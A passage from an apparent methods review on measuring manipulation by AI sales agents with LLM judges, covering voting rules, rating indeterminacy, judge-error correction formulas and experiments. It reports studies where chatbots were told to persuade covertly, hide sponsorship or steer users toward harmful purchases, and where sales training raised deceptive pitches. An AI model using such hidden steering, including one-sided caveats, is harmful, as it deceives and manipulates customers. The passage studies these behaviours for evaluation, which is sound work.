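Under a **unanimous vote**, the pitch isn't labeled manipulative, because two judges disagree. Unanimity prevents one overly strict judge from flagging a pitch alone, but it lets one lenient judge block every flag. Suppose three judges each correctly classify 80% of manipulative pitches and 80% of acceptable ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote catches 90% of manipulative pitches and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. A unanimous vote wrongly flags less than 1% of acceptable pitches but catches only 51% of manipulative ones.

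The better voting rule depends partly on how common manipulation is. If 10 of 1,000 pitches were manipulative, the majority vote would flag about 9 of them and 103 acceptable pitches, while the unanimous vote would flag about 5 of them and 8 acceptable ones. Real models share many errors, so both rules would perform worse than in this example.

In **expert adjudication**, a more experienced person decides the cases where the judges split. This works well when a split has a definite cause. An adjudicator might notice that judge 4 missed the line about the ex-husband, or ask the shop for a record that the judges lacked. But if all five judges read the line correctly and differ only over how much pressure is acceptable, the adjudicator gives a sixth opinion that overrides the others.

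Testers could ask the adjudicator to record why each split occurred and to overrule judges only for misreading or missing facts. They should also send the adjudicator some unanimous cases, since a panel can agree on a mistake.

The tester can also report how the judges voted, for example that three of five called the pitch manipulative. This shows that the case is disputed, but it doesn't settle whether the company should change the agent. The company still has to set a cut-off, such as reviewing every pitch that at least two judges flag.

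### What a majority vote leaves out

Researchers who study offensive language and emotion have made the strongest case for keeping the spread of ratings instead of pooling them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) lists assumptions behind majority voting, including that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. Neither assumption fits a text that offends some people and not others. In that paper, predicting each person's ratings instead of a single pooled label improved predictions of individual ratings by 22% and of how much people would disagree by 33%.

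A majority label can also represent some raters badly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each rater's labels with the majority's. For texts labelled for disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of 82 raters. Some of these raters may have been careless, and kappa can be low because a label is rare. But a tester who keeps only the majority label can't tell whether the outvoted raters were careless or consistently held a different view.

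Majority votes can also be inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example in which a majority vote labels one sentence as hate speech but not another with similar content. The same could happen with two versions of pitch D if judges changed their minds about different versions, or if different panels read them.

Modeling a few groups of raters may be enough, without modeling each rater separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree with one another and trains models to predict each group's labels. These models predicted labels better than either a majority vote or a separate model for every rater. In sales, one group might object to any use of a customer's private troubles and another only to lies. A tester could then report how often each group would object to what an agent says. But good predictions don't show which group is right, and none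 of these studies tested sales dialogues.

### When more than one label is reasonable

If each judge has to choose a single label, even the full spread of votes doesn't show how strongly each judge favored the label they chose. Judge 3 may be certain that pitch D is manipulative, or may think either label is reasonable and have picked one because the form required it.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition rating indeterminacy. It can arise from ambiguity, when the judge lacks context, or from vagueness, when nobody has defined the concept precisely enough. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes the same distinction. Pitches A and B are ambiguous because facts about a deadline are missing. With pitch D, the problem is mostly vagueness, since the judges can read exactly what the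 seller said.

In the usual method, forced choice, each judge picks one label. Guerdan and colleagues propose that judges instead mark every label they consider reasonable, and call the marked labels a response set. Suppose judges 3 and 4 mark both labels for pitch D, and the others keep their original answers. Four of the five judges (80%) have now marked "manipulative" and three (60%) have marked "acceptable". The shares add up to more than 100% because two judges count towards both.

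Under forced choice, the verdict depended on which answer the undecided judges picked. If judge 3 had picked "acceptable" instead, the majority would have cleared the seller, though no judge's opinion of the pitch would have changed. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to determine from forced-choice answers alone how many judges were undecided, because infinitely many combinations of firm and undecided judges would produce the same answers.

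Response sets let whoever uses the labels decide how to treat doubtful cases. A shop might remove any pitch that at least 70% of judges say could reasonably be called manipulative. It would then remove pitch D, which 80% of judges said could be, although only 60% chose that label when they had to pick one. An auditor deciding whether to accuse the shop of misconduct might set the cut-off at 90%, which pitch D would not reach.

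Models also differ in how they break ties, which matters when choosing one as a judge. Guerdan and colleagues asked models the same questions in both formats. When asked whether a summary was fluent, models that answered "no" would also have accepted "yes" about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. A model could therefore match people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about which answers are reasonable, or the reverse.

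Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models across 11 rating tasks and found that forced choice led testers to select judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first at judging toxic comments under forced choice and Mistral Small came seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small came first.

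These results partly depend on assumptions about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other labels the raters would have accepted. They tried a range of possibilities based on how the models behaved, but people may behave differently. The tasks also covered qualities such as relevance and toxicity, not sales pressure, so the 31% can't be used to estimate how badly a tester would choose a judge of manipulation.

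The remedy takes fairly little work. For a yes/no question, testers can add a "maybe" option and tell judges to use it only when both answers are reasonable. If they already have forced choices, they can collect both kinds of answer on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets would have. But marking every reasonable label takes more thought, and tired raters might use "maybe" to avoid a hard decision.

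The instruction "When in doubt, do not code" makes every judge resolve doubt in the same direction, which should improve agreement. But a 0 can then mean either that the tactic is absent or that the judge wasn't sure. The codebook gives judges an optional notes field for borderline cases, and a tester could count those notes instead of discarding them.

In sales dialogues, a single "maybe" option would still combine two kinds of doubt. The shop's records would settle a judge's doubt about pitch B, but a judge with every record may still think either label is reasonable for pitch D. Testers should offer "cannot tell from this evidence" and "both labels are reasonable" as separate answers, so they know whether to look for more records or report a real dispute.

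## Do judges' labels match what happens to customers?

Even if every judge calls pitch D manipulative, they agree only about how it reads. Testers can also measure whether the pitch changed the customer's choice, whether she noticed what the seller was doing, and whether she later regretted buying. Researchers have measured all three in experiments with AI agents. These measures are useful checks on a codebook, but none of them defines manipulation, because honest selling can also change a choice, go unnoticed or end in regret.

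### What customers choose

The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues show how much a sales agent can shift choices. Each of the 2,012 participants shopped under one of five conditions. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

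| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
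| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. When the chatbot was told to persuade, the rate of sponsored choices more than doubled, and the effect was similar for all five AI models in the experiment. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. People made fewer sponsored choices when the chatbot hid its intent, but still far more than with neutral descriptions.

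These rates measure influence, not manipulation. A tester can learn more from choices by deciding beforehand which options would be bad for the customer. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that did this with 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options before and after talking to an AI agent. In the shopping scenarios, one option met the imaginary customer's needs and budget. The others were a product that might not exist, one with needless features at too high a price, and one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget.

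A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden goal of steering people to one of the bad options, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second agent, 59.6% with the third and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for the second and neutral agents (62.3% and 35.8%), so the size of the gap between them is uncertain, but it is large either way.

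A bad choice doesn't prove manipulation. A tester who treated every switch to a harmful option as manipulation would accuse the neutral agent, which was trying to help, in more than a quarter of the financial cases. The participants also spent no money and were choosing for an imaginary customer, so they may have been easier to sway than real buyers.

### More tactics without more influence

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the third agent had a list of strategies but was no more effective than the second. If tactic labels predicted effects on customers, agents that used more tactics should usually change more minds. The third agent also rarely used the tactics judges most often look for. In the financial scenarios, it used urgency in 3.0% of its responses and guilt in 2.4%, but tried to make the user feel good in 29.8%.

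Akbulut and colleagues tested the link between labels and effects more directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model about public policy, investments or health supplements, and others read cards that argued for one side. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues over three times as often when the researchers explicitly told it to. Yet the people who talked to the model under those instructions were not significantly more likely to change their beliefs, sign a petition or donate than people whose model was given only a hidden goal.

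The explicit instruction did have more effect on some outcomes in the other two subjects. In the investment conversations, for example, it made people more likely to strengthen a belief they already leaned towards. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their model judge only there. The investment conversations therefore have outcomes but no labels, although they are the most relevant to sales because participants could stake a bonus on the plan they had discussed.

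In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt or fear correlated with less change in belief and behaviour. Disparaging other people or groups correlated with more change in belief, as did making participants doubt their surroundings. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) found a similar pattern for guilt in persuasion between people. The study analysed 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give part of their earnings from an online task to the charity Save the Children. Three language models labelled each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages, choosing from 41 persuasion strategies and nine labels for ordinary conversation, such as greetings. One message that counted as guilt induction read, "Kids are dying from hunger every minute.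 Don't you want to help stop that?"

The models agreed only moderately on individual strategies, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.54. But donation rates were about 23 percentage points lower in conversations labeled as containing guilt induction, whichever model supplied the labels. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations with guilt induction and 56.0% of the rest, based on labels from Qwen3, the main model.

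The three models' results overlap, so they aren't three independent confirmations of one finding. Qwen3 flagged 104 conversations, while the other two models flagged only 35 and 36. At least one of the other two also flagged 41 of Qwen3's 104, and Qwen3 alone flagged the remaining 63. People donated in only 30.2% of those 63, so the result doesn't depend on the 16 conversations that all three models flagged. A label can therefore be too unreliable for judging a single conversation and still be useful for comparing large groups of them.

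Persuaders may turn to guilt when someone is already refusing, so the lower donation rate doesn't show that guilt puts people off. The rate was 15.6% when guilt first appeared late in a conversation and 45.9% when it first appeared early. The early rate was not significantly below the rate without guilt. The models also read up to five earlier messages before labelling each one, so a reluctant reply may have made the next request look more like guilt-tripping. Either problem could also affect the policy conversations, where the model talking to a participant could respond to their resistance.

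Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. Judges' labels are mainly evidence of process harm. Even if guilt reduces sales, a tester should keep guilt-tripping in the codebook, because a seller who shames a customer and fails has still tried to manipulate her.

The charity conversations provide almost no evidence about false urgency. Qwen3 labeled 17 of the 10,600 messages as urgency and two as scarcity, and these labels don't separate true deadlines from false ones.

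### Steering with caveats and faint praise

The e-book experiments suggest that judges who look only for pressure could miss some of the most effective steering. Salvi and colleagues analyzed about 1,200 conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade. Within each conversation, they compared how often each of their codes appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of other books. They then tested which differences predicted the choice of a sponsored book.

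Active hedging, the code for off-putting caveats, was the strongest predictor of whether a customer chose a sponsored book. With the other codes held equal, customers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every rival book and never about a sponsored one than when it hedged equally about both. The corresponding difference was about 19 points for flat descriptions and about 12 for tying a book to the customer's tastes.

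Exaggerated praise had no significant association, but it may still work. Nearly every sponsored book got it and hardly any rival did, so there were few conversations without it to compare. The margins of error for hedging, flat descriptions and personal recommendations overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

These associations may not be causal, because each chatbot chose its own wording. A chatbot might have promoted one book harder to a customer who seemed open to suggestion and might have bought it anyway. Still, the pattern fits the results for the chatbot that hid its intent, which treated rival books more evenly and persuaded fewer people than the openly persuasive chatbot. Differences in the eleven codes statistically account for 57% of the gap in persuasion between the two.

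The mattress seller could steer the customer the same way without setting a deadline or mentioning the divorce. The seller might describe the expensive mattress in detail and say only that the cheaper one is "a basic foam model that some people find too firm". That could be true, and a helpful adviser might give the same warning, so a judge who reads the sentence alone has no reason to flag it. Even with the whole conversation, the judge would have to notice what the seller left out, and the Princeton researchers agreed less on flat description than on any other code.

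Testers can look for this steering by telling the agent to promote the cheap mattress in a random half of many conversations and the expensive one in the other half. If the agent warns about firmness mainly when told to promote the expensive mattress, it is using the warning to steer customers, whether or not the foam is firm.

### What customers notice

Anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could check judges' labels against whether customers noticed it, but awareness is hard to measure. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone who reported no bias scored zero.

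The 17.9% for the persuading chatbot is an average score, not the share of people who noticed bias. With that chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored (0.223 × 0.801 is about 0.179). With the chatbot that hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people reported no bias, but those who did could usually name books the chatbot had favoured.

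Some reports of bias were probably guesses. The published scores imply that about 12% of search users and 10% of people who used the neutral chatbot also reported bias, though they were much worse at naming the sponsored books. An auditor who relied on customers' suspicions would therefore miss most of the steering and get some complaints about agents whose wording was neutral.

The low score in the condition with labels is harder to interpret. Participants averaged only 35.1%, even though the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some products. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly announced promotion didn't count as bias. In either case, a low detection score doesn't prove that the influence was secret.

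People can also be steered even when they notice the attempt. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people talk to an AI shopping assistant and then make a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers told the assistant to steer people towards one product without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had steered them towards the other product. The attempt had a significant effect even on the 61% who noticed it, though somewhat smaller than on those who didn't.

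People can also notice a product without recognising the sales pitch. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertising, with unlabelled advertising in its answers, or with the same kind of advertising and a "Sponsored" link. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of those who received advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertisements. One participant said, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". About half of those given the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it.

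Participants rated a chatbot with unlabelled advertising highest for credibility and helpfulness. When the survey later raised advertising, many objected, and some called the practice manipulative or said they felt tricked. Tang and colleagues conclude that people found the advertising manipulative once they knew about it. That conclusion is broader than their counts support, because only 26 of the 179 participants, some of whom had seen no advertising, named manipulation as a drawback. But the change in attitude still makes it harder to match judges' labels to customers' views, because the same customer may give a different answer before and after learning who paid for the advice.

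Customer ratings would also have given poor warning of manipulation in the trial by Sabour and colleagues. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of people found the manipulative agent without a strategy list helpful, even though it often led them to worse choices. Without being asked, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 28.9% for the agent with the list and none for the neutral agent. The list may have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between the two manipulative agents could be due to chance.

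### Whether they regret it

The e-book experiments also come closest to measuring regret. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine conviction, because people who had just given in to the chatbot should have been more likely to take the cash.

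That reading is plausible but generous. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so most people can't have wanted their book very much. With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of five points. Keeping a book doesn't rule out manipulation either, since a persuasive description could make someone overvalue it.

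The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. Only about 35% had kept it at first, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

Most of this drop may have been a reaction to learning about the hidden sponsorship rather than to manipulation, because the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had used neutral descriptions. The difference of about 2 points between the two drops is small enough to be chance. People who had seen warnings and labels throughout changed their minds as often as those who had not, which suggests that the researchers' description of the experiment also affected the result.

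Participants made this second choice within minutes, before they could have read the book. A mattress customer might not know for weeks whether she had made a mistake, and by then she might regret the purchase because the mattress sags or because she has lost her job. A shop could get better evidence by randomly assigning customers to two versions of its agent and comparing return rates. If one version had more returns, someone would still have to read its conversations to find out whether it had manipulated customers or just recommended the wrong size.

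## What can a graded test show about how often an agent manipulates?

Few testers have return rates, so most rely on a graded test and report the share of conversations that a judge flags. This share is meant to measure how often the agent manipulates, but it also depends on how often the judge makes mistakes. Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them with simple algebra, but this doesn't settle what counts as a mistake when people disagree about what manipulation is.

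### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sales dialogues are manipulative, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 grades them all. The judge would correctly flag 80 of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 acceptable ones. The measured rate of manipulation would be 17% (170 flags) when the true rate is 10%, and only 80 of the 170 flags (47%) would be correct.

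If $\theta$ is the true rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the expected share of flagged dialogues is

$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term covers the manipulative dialogues the judge catches, and the second covers the acceptable ones it flags by mistake. When manipulation is rare, nearly all the dialogues are acceptable, so even a small false-flag rate adds a lot to the total.

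Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates the rate of manipulation when the true rate is low and understates it when the true rate is high. This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is one third. If the agent manipulated in 60% of dialogues, the test would report 52%.

A judge can estimate a rate fairly accurately while misclassifying many items, because its false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often models recommend items outside a catalogue, the judge got 24 items wrong (8 false positives and 16 false negatives), but its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. That judge may be good enough for estimating a rate, but a company shouldn't use it to decide which conversations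 to investigate.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula the same way and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the example, the formula gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07/0.70 = 10%, which is the true rate.

The denominator measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of dialogue. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50 has a denominator of only 0.10, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge better than random guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags both kinds of dialogue equally often, and the true rate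 can't be estimated from its flags.

The formula can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing although people confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the specificity, so the formula cannot recover the defects the judge missed.

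That study also corrected its count using a sensitivity measured in a different unit. Its judge caught about a fifth of the defect patterns that people had identified, but the test counted individual turns. The researchers therefore treat their correction only as a rough illustration. Testers of sales agents could easily make the same mistake if they measured a judge's sensitivity on whole conversations and used it to correct a count of flagged responses.

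### How much human labelling a correction needs

Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of dialogues that both people and the judge have labelled. If the set contains $m_1$ manipulative and $m_0$ acceptable dialogues, and the judge alone labels another $n$, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

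The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty from the tested dialogues, the specificity and the sensitivity. With 1,000 tested dialogues and a calibration set of 100 manipulative and 100 acceptable dialogues, the corrected rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, so labelling a million more dialogues with the judge would barely narrow the interval.

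The uncorrected result looks much more precise. A tester who ignored judge error would report 17%, with an interval of roughly 15% to 19%, which does not contain the true rate.

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how many dialogues of each kind to add. In this example, 175 acceptable and 25 manipulative dialogues would give a margin of about 7 points instead of 8.

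But the same human effort might be better used to label the agent's own conversations. If people labelled 200 of these, drawn at random, and the tester ignored the judge, the margin of error would be only about 4 points. With these error rates, the corrected judge gives a worse estimate than a modest human sample. The correction is more useful when the judge is very accurate, or when the tester can reuse one calibration set for many agents.

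Testers can also combine the two kinds of label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++, which starts with the share that people called manipulative in their sample and adjusts it using the judge:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the human rate in the sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's rate on the same dialogues, and $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$ is its rate on the dialogues without human labels. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge's labels follow the human labels more closely.

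For example, people might call 12% of 200 dialogues manipulative, while the judge flags 19% of those 200 and 17% of another 1,000. The human sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious dialogues than usual, so the estimate should come down. With a weight of 0.4 on the two-point difference, it falls from 12% to 11.2%. For a judge like the one above, the 1,000 model labels improve the estimate about as much as 70 extra human labels would. They slightly reduce the amount of human labeling needed but don't replace the human sample.

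### When the judge makes more mistakes about one agent

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the agent under test. For example, a second agent might also manipulate in 10% of its dialogues but have a warmer style. If the judge mistook some of this warmth for emotional pressure, its specificity might fall from 0.90 to 0.80. The judge would still flag 80 of the 100 manipulative dialogues, but it would also flag 180 of the 900 acceptable ones. The second agent would score 26% and the first 17%, although they manipulate equally often.

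Correcting both scores with error rates measured on the first agent's dialogues doesn't help much. The second agent's score drops from 26% to 23%, so it still looks more than twice as manipulative as the first. Even if the second agent manipulated half as often as the first, it would score 23% before correction and look worse. The correction recovers the second agent's true rate only if specificity is measured on that agent's own dialogues.

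*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls the assumption of equal errors "judge invariance". *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption, which it lists as a limitation, by applying one pair of error rates to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays accurate when the calibration and test data differ, whereas rival methods can become biased. This is true if only the share of manipulative dialogues changes, but it can't be true if the new agent's style changes how often the judge is wrong.

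Testers can check whether the judge's specificity differs between agents by having people read dialogues from each one. With about 200 acceptable dialogues per agent, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.80. Several of the biases described earlier, such as reactions to tone, could cause a fall like this.

### Three judges, 200 dialogues

Sensitivity and specificity make sense only if there is a correct label to compare the judge's label with. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree about the label, or that testers have settled any disagreement by a rule chosen in advance. For pitches like D, deciding on the correct label is the hardest part of the problem, and this assumption leaves it out.

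Suppose three judges read the same 200 dialogues. Judge 1 flags only knowingly false claims and finds 12 cases (6%). Judge 2 also flags appeals to a customer's private troubles and finds 30 (15%). Judge 3 flags any persistent pressure, even about a real deadline, and finds 70 (35%).

Collecting more dialogues would make each judge's rate more precise but wouldn't reduce the disagreement among the three judges. With 200 dialogues, the 95% intervals are about 3% to 9%, 10% to 20% and 28% to 42%. With 20,000, each rate would be accurate to within one percentage point.

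The correction can make the judges' rates agree, but the rate they agree on depends on whose definition of manipulation the tester chooses. Suppose judge 2 flags everything judge 1 does, and judge 3 flags everything judge 2 does. If the tester treats judge 2's labels as correct, judge 1 has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 1, and the correction raises its rate from 6% to 15%. Judge 3 has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of about 0.76, and the correction lowers its rate from 35% to 15%. If the tester treats judge 3's labels as correct instead, all three corrected rates are 35%.

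The human labels also have to be independent of the judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, and the paper says this could have pulled their answers towards it. That would make a judge look more accurate than it is.

A tester therefore has three kinds of uncertainty to report, and each needs a different treatment.

| | Sampling error | Judge error | Dispute over the definition |
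|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The agent happened to meet unusually easy customers | The judge mistakes pitch C for pitch D | People disagree about a true deadline that the seller repeats five times |
| **What reduces it** | More dialogues | A better judge, or more human labels | Choosing a definition |
| **What to report** | A confidence interval | Sensitivity and specificity with the counts behind them, and a corrected rate | A separate rate for each definition |

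A tester can easily underestimate sampling error when many labels come from one conversation. An agent that invents a deadline may repeat it in several later turns, so a tester learns less from 20 turns of one conversation than from 20 turns of different ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. Each time, it also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so its intervals cover both sampling error and judge error. A tester could do the same with whole conversations.

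An interval of this kind doesn't account for the judges' different definitions of manipulation. Averaging their three rates would give 19%, which doesn't match any of those definitions. Publishing all three rates and stating what each judge counted is more useful. A regulator who cares only about false claims can then use the 6%, and a shop that wants to avoid any complaint can use the 35%.

### The gap between 75% and 10%

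In *ChatbotManip*, raters labelled 75% of conversations manipulative when the chatbot was told to persuade and 10% when it was told to help. The formula shows how different patterns of error would change this 65-point gap.

If the raters made mistakes equally often in both groups, the true gap would be larger than the published one. Subtracting one group's expected rate from the other's gives

$$p_1 - p_2 = (Se + Sp - 1)(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

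Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels out the false flags and leaves the true gap multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, that multiplier is 0.80, so a reported gap of 65 points implies a true gap of about 81.

But raters may also react to persuasion itself. A chatbot that keeps returning to a premium upgrade sounds pushier than one that answers questions, so raters may flag it more readily even when it does nothing wrong. The table varies only the specificity for persuasive conversations. It keeps the sensitivity at 0.90 and the specificity for helpful conversations at 0.90, which puts the true rate of manipulation in helpful conversations at zero.

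| Acceptable persuasive conversations that raters flag | True rate behind the reported 75% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 75% | 0% |

The ranking is hard to overturn. On these assumptions, the difference would disappear only if raters flagged three quarters of acceptable persuasive conversations as manipulative, and no published evidence suggests that they made mistakes that often. The 75% is much less reliable as an absolute rate, because the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 81%, depending on how often raters mistake ordinary persuasion for manipulation.

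Contro and colleagues couldn't measure that error because they used their raters' labels as the reference. Someone who thinks it's acceptable for a chatbot to take a company's side could say the raters mislabeled most of the same conversations.

### Training models to win sales

Small rates need even more care. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to sell makes them less honest. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics based on Amazon's product descriptions. Simulated customers with different personalities chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches that the trained and untrained models wrote for 1,024 new products.

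The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a relative change. The judge flagged 2.28% of Llama's pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards, a difference of about three pitches in 1,024.

The two figures also come from different experiments. After the simpler training, Llama's pitches won 56.3% of head-to-head choices, and the flag rate rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came after training that also used customers' comments, when Llama's pitches won 55.9% of choices.

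The researchers ran the judge three times and report each result in their appendix. The results for Llama, converted from percentages to numbers of pitches, are as follows.

| Run of the judge | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 28 |
| Second | 26 | 26 |
| Third | 26 | 26 |

In two of the three runs, the judge flagged the same number of pitches before and after training. The whole 14.0% increase comes from the first run, in which the judge flagged eight fewer of the untrained model's pitches than in the other two. The paper reports a spread of 4.2% around the 14.0%, but this covers only the runs after training, and the spread before training was 19.7%.

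Sampling error also weakens the comparison. If the two sets of pitches are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 1.7. Both models wrote about the same products, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval, but it would need the label for each pitch.

The human check on the judge was also small, with ten pitches that people labelled as misrepresenting the product and ten that they labelled as acceptable. The judge caught eight of the first group and flagged none of the second. With only ten acceptable pitches, its specificity could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%. The check therefore can't rule out a false-flag rate of 2.3%, which would be enough to account for every flag on the untrained Llama model.

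It is also unclear how the researchers found ten misleading pitches. At a rate near 2%, they would have had to read several hundred at random. If they took pitches that the judge had already flagged, the two disagreements would be false alarms instead of misses.

The wording of the judge's instructions is another problem. The judge must decide whether a pitch would "directly or indirectly recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" that is probably unfair or deceptive. A pitch that invents a feature is deceptive, but it doesn't obviously recommend deception, so a judge that takes the instructions literally could fail to flag it.

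A stricter standard of proof might also remove some cases. In the paper's main example, the trained model says that a watch case is made of silicone, which the product description never mentions. El and Zou call this a fabricated detail. Under the e-book codebook it would probably count as embellishment, because the description doesn't contradict it and many watch cases are silicone. Another example, "high-quality materials", is vague praise of the kind that consumer law generally tolerates.

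The evidence is better for the direction of the change than for its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, income and similar facts. Across two models, two training methods and two kinds of customer, the rate of flagged pitches rose in all eight comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since each untrained model served as the baseline for two of them. In the clearest case, Llama's rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training had a higher rate than every run before it.

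The link with sales is less consistent. With the original customers, Qwen had the largest relative increase in flagged pitches (57.1%) but gained almost no sales. Llama's gain seems real, because human participants preferred its trained pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). Only 38 people made those choices, across 49 products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 925 independent answers would be. A cautious reader could accept that training made Llama's pitches more appealing and may have made some less accurate, but not that deception rose by 14%.

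### Google DeepMind's propensity rates

Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge much more thoroughly. Their tests used Gemini 3 Pro, and at least two outside experts labeled a validation set of clear examples for the eight manipulative cues. On this set, accuracy was 94.8%, precision was 92.8% and recall was 93.8%, which implies a specificity of about 95%.

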